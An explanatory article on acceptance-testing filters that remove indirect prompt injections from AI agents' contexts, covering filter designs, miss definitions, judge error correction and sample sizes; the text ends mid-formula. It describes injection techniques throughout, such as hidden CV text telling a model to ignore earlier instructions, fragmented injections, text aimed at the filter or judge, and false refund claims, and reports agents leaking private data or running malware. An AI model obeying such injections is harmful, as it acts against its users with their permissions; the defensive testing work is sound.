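# Acceptance testing of filters that remove injected instructions from an AI agent's context

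## What does a context filter do, and what is an acceptance test for one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a job for a user by calling tools that open emails, fetch web pages, search databases or make payments. Whatever the tools return goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when deciding what to do next. The context therefore contains both the user's request and the text of every page and email the agent has opened, and language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone who controls a web page can write an instruction into it, and an agent that opens the page may carry out that instruction using the user's permissions.

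This is called indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where an agent will come across it. The planted instruction is called an injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists demonstrations against real products. Injections in public Slack channels got Slack's AI agent to leak information from private channels, and a web page got a computer-using version of Anthropic's Claude to download and run malware.

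A context filter (or sanitizer) is one defence against prompt injection. It edits untrusted content from the tools to remove injected instructions before the text reaches the agent model, the language model that will act on it.

### A CV with one extra sentence

Wang and colleagues use a job application as their example. An employer asks an agent to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The employer's request is trusted, but the CV is untrusted because the candidate wrote it. The candidate has added a sentence between the education and work experience sections, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that this person is the best fit. The sentence is in white text on a white page, so human readers don't see it.

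The agent calls a tool that opens the file and returns all of its text, including the white letters. The filter edits that text, and the agent model then reads the employer's request with the edited version and writes the summary. If the filter works correctly, the edited version keeps the education and experience intact and leaves out the planted sentence.

The filter can make two kinds of error. One is a miss, where the injected sentence survives, or enough of it to still work. The other is a false removal, where the filter deletes something the employer needed, such as a legitimate instruction to contact the referees only after an interview.

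An injection that the filter misses does not always do harm, because the agent model may ignore it. The filter's recall (the share of injections it removes) is therefore different from the attack success rate (the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted). The attack success rate measures the whole system, including the agent model.

### Detectors and limits on actions

A detector, by contrast, would judge the same CV as a whole and block it if the verdict was bad, so the employer would get no summary. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, object that this stops the agent even when only part of a tool's output looks suspicious. They add that the traffic of a real system is overwhelmingly harmless, so false alarms mostly affect ordinary users. Blocking whole documents also means that anyone who can post a comment on a page can get the entire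 page blocked.

Detectors are easier to test than filters. Each verdict is right or wrong, so two rates describe a detector's errors: the share of clean documents it flags and the share of contaminated ones it lets through. A filter outputs text, and somebody has to decide whether what remains of the injection is still dangerous.

Some designs mix the two. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) appends a harmless dummy instruction to the incoming text, then has a language model mask, rephrase or remove every instruction it finds. The agent halts if the dummy survives, which means something has interfered with the rewriting, or if a later check still finds an instruction. A tester has to count those halts separately, because nothing harmful got through but the user didn't get the job done either.

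The other defence closely related to a filter limits what the agent may do. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines a filter with a check on destinations. When the agent proposes to send an email or a payment, the check looks at the recipient or account. It generally allows the call if the user named that target or if a tool returned it in a field meant for addresses or accounts, such as the sender field of an email. An address that appears only in the free text of a message does not qualify, with some exceptions for targets the user's task implies. The check can stop a theft even after the agent's model has read the injection and started to follow it.

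A check on targets does little for the employer with the CV, because the slanted summary goes to the person who asked for it. Lim and colleagues say that no such check can cover injected text in an answer, and they use a separate rule to strip injected endorsements from answers. An acceptance test should run the filter with such limits switched off or score the filter's output directly. Otherwise the limits will catch some of the filter's misses, and the test will overstate how well the filter works.

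### How five filters work, and what each takes for granted

Every filter is based on some idea of what injections look like. Attackers will look for injections that don't fit that idea, so a test containing only injections that do is close to worthless.

DataFilter rewrites. It is a language model of eight billion parameters that takes in the user's request and the untrusted text together and writes the text out again without the injection. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples, each made up of an instruction and some data. Into the data of one example they spliced the instruction and data of another, sometimes introduced by a phrase telling the model to ignore what came before, sometimes by a fake answer that makes the original job look finished. The correct output was the first example's data alone. They also included every example in its clean form, with the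 unchanged text as the correct output, so that the filter would learn to leave clean documents alone. In symbols, training minimises

−log p(x_clean | u, x)

where u is the user's request, x the text as it arrives and x_clean the same text without the injection. The smaller this quantity, the more probable the filter makes the clean text.

The filter needs the user's request as part of its input because harmless text is often full of commands. Wang and colleagues mention an email of to-do items in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel tasks for agents. A filter that deleted every command would leave nothing of that email, so DataFilter removes imperative sentences that are extraneous to the user's task. It therefore assumes that an injection contains an imperative sentence and that this sentence is extraneous to the task. A test should challenge both assumptions, using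 injections phrased as descriptions and injections that appear to be part of the task. Wang and colleagues include attacks that refer to the user's task, but they leave out attacks in which a program searches for the most effective wording, because they consider these harder to carry out, particularly against closed models.

In early experiments, the rewriting filter sometimes deleted the injection and then made up the rest of the document. Wang and colleagues changed the training to prevent this, but a tester should still compare the output with the input to check for additions as well as deletions.

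CommandSans only deletes text and never rewrites it. A small model of 279 million parameters labels each token (a word or a piece of one) as part of an instruction to an AI or not, and the filter removes the tokens labeled as instructions. It ignores the user's request and whether an instruction is malicious, so it removes a harmless request to an AI assistant as well as an attempted theft. This follows the principle, which the abstract of *CommandSans* borrows from computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. The filter leaves instructions to people in place. In one training email, for example, the lines asking the recipient to post an application and make a payment are not marked for removal, but a note to the recipient's email assistant is.

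Das and colleagues chose a model too simple to follow instructions because a filter that follows instructions can itself be injected. When they gave the same marking task to GPT-4, they could plant text that told it to skip certain passages, and it skipped them. DataFilter was built from a model that does follow instructions, so its tests should include text aimed at the filter as well as at the agent.

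CommandSans assumes that an injection takes the form of an instruction to an AI. Das and colleagues admit that an attacker can rewrite the command as someone else's compliance rules that are already in force. I expect instructions with an unclear addressee to be another weak point. For example, a line in a CV that asks "the reader" to rank this candidate first could be meant for a recruiter or a machine.

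PISanitizer lets a model obey and watches what it obeys. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, give a separate language model the untrusted text with an instruction to do anything the text says, and have it produce a single token of output. For every token they produce, models of this type compute attention weights, which express how strongly each earlier token feeds into the result. They do so many times over, in several "heads" within each of many layers. Geng and colleagues average the weights over the heads of each layer and keep the highest layer average:

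s_k = max over layers l of (1/H) Σ_h a_k(l, h)

Here a_k(l, h) is the weight on token k in head h of layer l, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The filter smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks, merges nearby peaks (for example, those ten tokens apart) and deletes the highest-scoring group if its score exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times in case the attacker has planted several injections.

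This step deliberately excludes the employer's request, because a model summarising the CV would correctly attend to the candidate's degrees and jobs, and the filter would then delete them.

Geng and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma for the attacker, since the more forcefully an injection compels a model, the easier it is to notice. The dilemma holds only if the separate model and the agent model respond to the same text in the same way, and they can be quite different models, such as a small open one and GPT-5. The injection must also take effect at once, because the filter looks at one token of output. The test should therefore include instructions that apply only when somebody is assessing a job application, or only at a later step, since these might not affect the separate model.

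*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) presents a filter that keeps only the data an agent expects from a tool, rather than looking for injections. The model first states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts the data that fit and discards the rest. An agent that needs an email address gets the address and never reads the comments field next to it. The method assumes that an injection cannot fit the expected format, which is a safe assumption for a date or an age. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against a false value in the right format, so if a contact record gives the attacker's address as the doctor's, the payment goes to the attacker.

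A CV has no set format. For long free text, Yu and colleagues add a module named CheckTool, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text counts as safe and passes through unchanged. If it does, a model can then cut out the passages that triggered the call. The sentence planted in the CV asks for praise, which needs no tool, so the text is safe by CheckTool's criterion. A test that counted only unauthorised tool calls would miss this failure.

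SPILLWAY's filter uses fixed rules rather than a model. The rules remove forged conversation turns, which are text made to look like messages from the user or the system. They also put a placeholder where text addresses the agent about its task, dictates a tool call or claims that a payee's account has changed. The filter always treats the same text the same way, which is convenient for testing, but it relies on attackers writing in ways the rules cover. One rule matches the wrapper that AgentDojo puts around its standard injections, so a perfect score on those injections could show only that the rule detects the benchmark's wrapper. Lim and colleagues also run attacks from other sources, which are more informative.

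### The six choices of an acceptance test

An acceptance test gives a yes or no answer to whether a filter should be installed, whereas a benchmark ranks filters. It is an old idea from manufacturing, where a buyer inspects a sample before accepting the whole shipment. The tester chooses the sample, defines failure and sets the rule for passing before the filter processes any documents, because a tester who could redefine failure afterwards could pass any filter.

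Suppose a recruitment firm wants to put a filter in front of its CV-reading agent. It has six choices to make.

1. The population is the set of cases the result will speak for. "English-language CVs containing an injection of one of the kinds on this list" is a population. So is "CVs from attackers who know which filter we use", and a result for one says little about the other.
2. The unit is what counts as one case. It could be a token, an injection, a document or a whole campaign by an attacker who keeps trying. Das and colleagues report recall both per token and per sample, and the two can come far apart: a filter that deletes nine tenths of every injection scores 90% per token, whether the remaining tenth is harmless or still does the attacker's work.
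3. The definition of a miss says when an injection counts as having survived.
4. The required recall is the lowest recall the firm will put up with. It should depend on the damage a miss can do, so an agent that makes payments needs a higher figure than one that writes summaries.
5. The confidence level says how sure the firm wants to be that the filter meets the requirement.
6. The decision rule turns the count of misses into accept or reject.

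The firm also needs a limit on false removals, checked on a sample of clean CVs, because otherwise a filter that deleted every document in full would score best.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

Say the firm receives 10,000 CVs a year and 30 of them contain an injection. The prevalence, the share of documents with an injection, is 0.3%. A filter with a recall of 90% removes the injection from 27 of these CVs and misses the other 3. If it also spoils one clean CV in a hundred, it spoils about 100 a year, which is why Das and colleagues' concern about ordinary traffic matters.

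In practice the firm doesn't know the filter's recall and has to estimate it. It decides to require a recall of 90% at a confidence level of 95%, so it plants injections in 29 randomly drawn CVs and accepts the filter only if it removes all 29. If the cases are independent, a filter with a recall of 90% would pass with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%.

If the filter removes all 29 injections, the firm can compute a 95% lower confidence bound on its true recall. The bound is 90.2%, the recall at which a filter would have exactly a 5% chance of removing all 29. If the filter misses one injection, the observed recall is still 96.6%, but the bound drops to about 85% and the firm rejects the filter. The 95% means that if such a test were repeated many times, the bound would be at or below the true recall at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular filter is good. Lim and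 colleagues use this type of bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, for attack success, and like the firm, they have to treat their cases as independent.

The firm can accept a bad filter or reject a good one. The first error is unlikely under its rule, since a filter with a recall of 90% or less passes in fewer than one test in twenty. But a filter with a true recall of 98% removes all 29 injections with probability 0.98^29, about 56%, so the firm would reject it 44% of the time, and might then run the agent with no filter or buy a worse one. If the firm allowed a miss or two among the same 29, it would accept more good filters but also more bad ones. To reduce both errors, it has to plant more injections.

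## What counts as a missed injection?

Suppose the recruitment firm plants an injection in each of 100 CVs. The filter deletes 60 of the injections completely. In 25 CVs it removes the request to praise the candidate but leaves other parts of the injection, such as the words telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In the other 15 the request remains, and the agent model obeys it in 3 of them.

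The filter's recall is 60% if any leftover injected text counts as a miss, 85% if only a surviving request counts, and 97% if a miss also requires the agent model to obey the request. The firm requires 90% recall, so the filter passes only if the firm chooses the third definition.

### Leftover text, a live request or an obedient model

The easiest method is to search for leftover text, because the tester knows what was injected and needs no agent model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, planted instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda in two sets of 900 documents and checked whether each instruction was absent from the filtered text. A filter can pass a search for the exact instruction by deleting one unimportant word, and it can fail a search for any leftover word by leaving harmless fragments. A filter that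 rewrites text, such as DataFilter, may also paraphrase the injection, in which case no comparison of words will find it.

Under a better definition, the filter has missed an injection if a reader of the filtered text could still work out its whole operative part, meaning what the attacker can't do without. This is usually an action and its target, such as the payment and the account number in an invoice, or the praise in the CV. The tester marks the operative part before the test. A person or another model then has to judge whether a reader could still work it out, which costs money and introduces errors.

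The tester can also run the agent and check whether it follows the injected instruction. Chen and colleagues gave every planted instruction a probe, such as a web address that should appear in the answer only if the model obeyed. This is easy to score, but the result depends on the agent model as much as on the filter.

### Partial removal, and instructions that the filter creates

The share of injected words a filter deletes is a poor guide to whether the injection still works. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a filter that cuts a document into segments, uses a trained detector to find the contaminated ones and deletes them. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack tasks, it found only 73% of the injected words, but attack success fell by about 95%, from 0.92 to 0.05, because the words it missed were mostly unimportant. In the office tasks, it found 90% of the injected words, but attack success fell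 by only about 74%, from 0.23 to 0.06.

A filter can also create an instruction that wasn't in the document. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a request through a page and separate them with bait that the filter is sure to delete. Deleting the bait joins the pieces. Filters that strip forbidden tags from web pages have the same weakness. If an attacker hides one tag inside another, deleting the inner tag completes the outer one.

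In the *PromptLocate* experiments, a standard detector missed 81% of contaminated segments when it checked them one at a time, and a version trained on segments still missed 63%. The filter therefore finds the shortest opening stretch of the document that the detector flags, deletes the last segment of that stretch, and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags what remains.

This kind of damage can happen without an attacker. If a bank's notice tells customers never to share their password, a filter that deletes too much could remove the "never" and reverse the warning.

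The tester should score the text that comes out of the filter and ignore the log of what the filter deleted. The tester can also run the output through the filter again. If the second pass deletes something, the first pass left or created text that the filter treats as an injection. A second pass that deletes nothing proves little, because the filter misses the same kinds of injection both times.

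There is some evidence that defences can make attacks more successful. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested five defences on six models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written by the user to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. In 11 of the 30 combinations, more attacks succeeded with the defence than without it. The largest rise, from 24 to 38 successful attacks in 100, came from a defence that swaps random characters in the prompt. Jailbreaks are not injections, and many of the 11 rises were small enough to be due to chance. Still, it takes little effort to run the same attacks without the filter and check whether any succeed only on the filtered text.

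### Why attack success is not recall

For an attack to succeed, the filter has to miss the injection and the agent model has to obey it. Roughly, then,

attack success rate ≈ miss rate × obedience rate

where the obedience rate is the share of surviving injections that the agent model obeys. Take a filter that misses 20% of injections. In front of a model that obeys 5% of the survivors, attack success is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. In front of a model that obeys 60%, it is 12%. The filter's recall is 80% both times.

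Published figures from Chen and colleagues can be used to check the formula. One of their filters, which uses a small model to find and remove the injected passage, missed 57.67% of injections that were in the middle of a document and began with a fake answer to the user's question. The table multiplies this miss rate by how often each of three agent models followed the same kind of injection with no filter.

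| Agent model | Attack success, no filter | Predicted with filter | Measured with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.22% | 20.3% | 19.22% |
| Qwen2 7B | 78.00% | 45.0% | 43.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.55% | 42.4% | 40.77% |

These predictions are all within two percentage points of the measured rates. The formula is less accurate when the injections the filter misses differ from those it catches. Another filter in the same study, which judges documents sentence by sentence, missed 10.34% of plainly worded injections at the end of a document. Qwen2 obeyed 47.44% of such injections with no filter, so the formula predicts an attack success rate of 4.9%. Chen and colleagues measured 0.77%, which means Qwen2 obeyed only about 7% of the injections the filter missed.

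Attack success can be low even when the filter is weak. Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor, a filter that prompts GPT-4.1 to identify the injection and then deletes the matching text. Against injections that imitate several turns of conversation, attack success with PromptArmor was 3.6% for GPT-4o and 58.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without a filter it was 4.9% and 89.8%, so PromptArmor stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that worked on GPT-4o and a third of those that worked on Llama. The rate for GPT-4o was low mainly because the model rarely followed these injections even without a filter.

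Inferring a filter's miss rate from attack success is risky. In the same experiment, DataFilter cut attack success from 4.9% to 2.4% for GPT-4o and from 89.8% to 3.9% for Llama, which would suggest that it missed about half of the injections in the GPT-4o test and 4% in the Llama test. The scoring may explain this discrepancy, because it counts a success whenever an expected answer appears in the output, and some outputs will contain that answer by accident. *PromptLocate* reports a similar effect. When the user and the attacker both wanted the sentiment of a text classified, the attack score stayed at 0.06 even after exact removal of the injection, because a wrong answer for the user can happen to be the right one for the attacker.

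Scoring by obedience also makes the firm's test far too easy. The firm accepts a filter that has no failures on 29 planted injections. If every surviving injection counts as a failure, a filter that misses 20% of injections passes with probability 0.8^29, or 0.15%. If a surviving injection counts only when the agent model obeys it, and the model obeys 5% of them, the failure rate falls to 1% and the same filter passes with probability 0.99^29, about 75%.

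### Which measure to accept on

A firm buying a filter should base acceptance on the miss rate, counting a miss whenever the operative part of an injection remains after filtering. That rate is still useful if the firm later changes its agent model or uses the filter with several models. Counting any leftover injected text as a miss is reasonable if the filter only deletes text and a miss would do so much damage that the firm would rather reject a few good filters than argue about whether leftover fragments matter.

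Attack success is the right measure for approving a complete agent whose model, filter and limits on actions are fixed. The firm must repeat the test when any of these changes, and a new kind of attack may make misses more harmful as well as more common. Attack success is also the closest measure of the harm the firm should expect, although models may follow injections found on the web less often than those planted in tests.

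When it's unclear from the filtered text whether an injection would still work, the tester can give the document to several models that follow instructions very readily, run each several times, and count a miss if any model follows the injection even once. The filter's own model shouldn't be among them. PISanitizer, for example, deletes what its own model attends to, so a test with that model would be close to circular.

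### To-do lists and false refund claims

So far the firm has known which sentences are injections, but this is not always obvious. Some commands are legitimate, like those in AgentDojo's to-do email, and some attacks contain no command. For example, a buyer's complaint that misquotes a shop's refund policy can cost the shop money.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted text as an injection, however it is worded, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The paper studies what it calls task tampering, where the attacker corrupts the job the agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one.

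In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer's figure is an injection because the buyer has no authority to set the refund. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

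Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this kind, set in a company's office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. Within a case, the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome stay the same and only the planted argument changes. The attacker can demand the outcome directly or make a false claim that leads to it, for example that the system won't accept a smaller refund or that paying one will trigger a chargeback. There are six types of argument, with up to three versions of each per case, which gives 1,343 attacks. Another 90 attacks, one per case, combine several types.

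All the attacks were run on five agent models, with and without a filter. The filter was the part of a defence called DRIFT that masks instructions in tool results when they conflict with the user's request. The table gives the average attack success for the 1,343 single-type attacks.

| What the planted text does | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Demands the outcome | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Misstates the rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
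| Misstates the consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Misstates the available options | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Misstates what a displayed value means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter's removal rates explain the last two rows. For two of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that it completely removed 78–85% of direct demands, but only 26–34% of attacks that misstated a value's meaning or the current facts. The gap remained when they reworded the attacks to get past a different detector. So the filter's recall is around 80% or around 30%, depending on which attacks the tester counts as injections.

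A filter cannot catch a false refund claim if it reads the buyer's complaint without the order record. A later check could compare the refund with the record, but it would have to look at the amount. Zhang and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a policy. It reduced average attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because a tampered refund uses the same tool as a legitimate one.

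Authority can also be hard to judge. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases for the benchmark. They agreed 98.2% of the time on whether accepting the planted text would cause the harmful outcome, but only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision.

The firm should list planted instructions and falsified data separately and calculate recall for each, because a tester could raise the recall on a pooled list by planting more of the easy attacks. The required recall applies to planted instructions. For falsified data, the firm can set a lower requirement or name another defence that must handle them. To-do lists and other legitimate commands belong among the clean documents, and the filter should leave them in place.

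### Counting false removals

Wang and colleagues trained a filter without showing it the user's request. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0% by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including instructions the user needed. If filters were judged only by missed injections, this one would have scored better than DataFilter, the filter they published.

When a filter deletes harmless content, the agent may fail to complete its task. In tests without attacks, a GPT-4o agent completed 81.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with no filter, 79.4% with DataFilter and 72.2% with PromptArmor. Wang and colleagues say PromptArmor sometimes deletes harmless content.

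The firm should also count a false removal when the filter deletes something its agent needed. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of documents, and it flagged none of the clean documents from that collection but 12.44% of those from another. Agent models still answered questions about as accurately when the detector was combined with filters, because the filters rarely deleted the answer. Losing a sentence may not harm an agent that is looking up one fact, but a recruiter may need the whole CV, so the firm should test for false removals with clean CVs from its own traffic.

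The acceptance test should also check whether the filter removes legitimate text from CVs that contain injections, since a filter can cut into the text around an injection. In AgentDojo's travel and office tasks, about one in seven words that *PromptLocate*'s filter marked as injected were not part of the injection.

The DRIFT filter redacted a legitimate tool result in 1.1–4.8% of runs. At those rates, it would damage 110 to 480 of the firm's 10,000 CVs a year.

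### When the judge makes mistakes

With thousands of filtered documents to check, the tester will usually use a language model to judge which ones still contain a live injection. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real misses it labels as misses. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it labels as harmless.

Suppose a filter misses 100 of 10,000 injections, or 1%, and removes the other 9,900. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity correctly flags 90 of the misses and wrongly flags 99 of the successful removals. That gives 189 reported misses, or 1.89%, nearly twice the true rate.

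In general, if θ is the true miss rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the judge reports

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, the correction gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

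The same judge overstates miss rates below about 9% and understates higher ones, so a filter that misses 20% of injections appears to miss 18.8%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the judge's reported miss rate. If the firm tolerates a miss rate of α, it compares the reported rate with (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)α. With this judge, the adjusted mark is 9.9% for a firm that tolerates 10%, so the correction hardly matters, but it is 1.89% for a firm that tolerates 1%.

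Both methods need the judge's error rates, which are measured on a calibration set of outputs that people have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of comments to test how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Judging injections is a different task, but a judge with that specificity would wrongly count 3.2% of a perfect filter's outputs as misses.

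The judge's error rates are also uncertain, and for a good filter the corrected miss rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity in the example is 98.5%, a reported miss rate of 1.89% means a true miss rate of 0.44%. If a tester has people label 100 harmless outputs and finds that the judge got one wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the specificity is 94.6% to 99.97%, which is compatible with any true miss rate from zero to about 2%.

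The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. The study of AI reviewers did this by recalculating the result 10,000 times, each time with a fresh draw of papers and of plausible error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives its own interval and a way to allocate the human labelling to shorten it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, as when a judge does little better than guessing.

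When misses are rare, it is simpler for a person to read every document the judge flags. In the example, the person reads 189 documents and finds 90 real misses. The count then needs correcting only for the judge's sensitivity, and 90 / 0.9 gives 100 misses. The tester can measure sensitivity on documents that still contain a working injection. If the judge catches 18 of 20, its sensitivity is somewhere between 68% and 99%, which puts the true number of misses between 91 and 132.

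Overall agreement with human annotators can't replace the two separate rates. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators agreed with 97.2% of their automatic scores. The 2.8% disagreement is larger than the 2.4% attack success rate they found for direct demands with the filter in place. But the agreement figure combines judgements about attacks with judgements about whether the agent finished its task, so we can't tell from it how many of those successes were real.

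The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the calibration set. One filter may leave paraphrases and another fragments, and a judge may find one much easier to spot than the other, so each filter needs its own calibration. A harder problem is that the judge reads the surviving injections, so an attacker can use them to instruct it to call the document clean, much as Das and colleagues got GPT-4 to skip passages it was supposed to mark. The calibration set should include injections of this kind, or the tester will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

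## How many planted injections must the filter catch?

The recruitment firm's first plan needed only 29 injections because the firm required a recall of just 90%. Suppose it now wants a filter for an agent that pays invoices, where one missed injection can cost thousands of dollars, so it raises the required recall to 99%.

To test the filter, the firm draws clean documents at random from its own traffic, plants one injection in each and runs the filter on them. It then counts the outputs in which the operative part of the injection survives.

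The firm should add the injection to the document without changing the existing text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that AgentDojo sometimes overwrites text the user's task depends on, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails whatever the filter does. After they fixed this and some overly strict scoring rules, the share of tasks an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. A firm that made the same mistake would blame its filter for deleting text that the injection had already overwritten.

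### No misses allowed

Call the filter's miss rate p. The filter catches any one injection with probability 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, it catches all n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

The firm wants a filter that misses 1% or more to pass at most one time in twenty. It therefore needs the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

So the firm plants 299 injections and accepts the filter only if it removes them all. By the same calculation, the firm would need to plant 2,995 injections to show a recall of 99.9%.

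For small p, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Conversely, if there are no misses in n trials, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the idea to any number of misses. If the filter misses k of n injections, the upper bound on its miss rate is the value p_U at which k or fewer misses would occur with a probability of exactly 5%:

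Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n injections get through. When k = 0, only one term remains, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the filter misses none of 299 injections, the bound is 0.997%, just inside the firm's requirement. If it misses one, the bound is 1.58% and the filter fails.

Many evaluations of language models use the normal approximation instead, which takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This method fails when the filter misses no injections, which is the case that matters here. After 299 catches and no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and wrongly implies that the filter is perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals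 labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or an approximation called the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider on average than they need to be. I would still choose Clopper–Pearson for an acceptance test. With a one-sided Wilson bound, catching all of 268 planted injections would be enough to claim 99% recall, but a filter with a recall of exactly 99% would pass that test 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the firm set as its limit.

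### What the zero-miss plan does to good filters

A filter with a recall of 99.5% misses half as many injections as the firm allows. Its probability of passing the 299 plan is 0.995^299, or 22%, so the firm would still reject it almost four times out of five.

Allowing one miss helps but takes 473 injections, and allowing two takes 628. Each plan accepts a filter of exactly 99% recall at most 5% of the time, but the plans differ considerably in how often they accept better filters.

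| True recall | 299 planted, no miss | 473 planted, up to 1 miss | 628 planted, up to 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 99.8% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 92% | 97% |

Each column gives a few points on an operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true quality of the goods. An ideal test would reject every filter below 99% and accept every filter above it, so its curve would be a step. Real curves slope, and they get steeper as the sample grows. Manufacturers call the chance of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. All three plans hold the consumer's risk at 5%, and the extra injections in the larger plans reduce the producer's risk.

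The firm should therefore estimate how good the available filters are likely to be. If it expects recalls around 99.9%, the 628-injection plan will accept nearly all such filters. If it expects 99.5%, even that plan will reject most of them. To accept a 99.5% filter four times out of five, the firm needs about 1,940 injections with up to 12 misses allowed.

The firm has to choose the plan before it starts. If it begins with 299 injections, sees one miss and then plants another 174 to use the 473 plan, its chance of accepting a filter that catches 99% of injections rises from 5% to 7.6%. The later section on stopping rules covers this problem.

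### How rare a miss can a fixed test set rule out?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result on a fixed test set provides. The paper covers harmful outputs from language models rather than filters, but the same formula applies to zero harmful outputs in n prompts and zero misses in n injections. Its results therefore carry over as long as the trials are roughly independent.

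Kaur calls it false certification when a model that sometimes fails passes a test with no failures. This table gives the probability of false certification for several test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
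| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Passing 520 trials without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against 0.01%, because a model that fails once in 10,000 trials would pass all 520 95% of the time.

Kaur's evidential ceiling puts a number on this. It is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one, given how many trials the tester can afford. For a clean result the factor is

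Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the unacceptable rate and p_s the acceptable one. Suppose the invoice firm thinks its filter is equally likely to miss 1% or 0.5% of injections. After 299 injections without a miss, Λ is 0.22, so the odds are now about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the better filter. That is less impressive than "95% confidence" sounds. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials, and a hundredfold takes 915.

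How far the odds need to move depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule is to accept the filter when Λ is at most 1/(L·O), where L is how many times worse it is to accept a bad filter than to reject a good one, and O is the prior odds that the filter is bad. A firm that starts from even odds and sets L at 100 needs Λ to be 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean trials.

Turning the formula around gives the failure rate below which no affordable test can deliver the required evidence:

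p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N_max · (1 − r))

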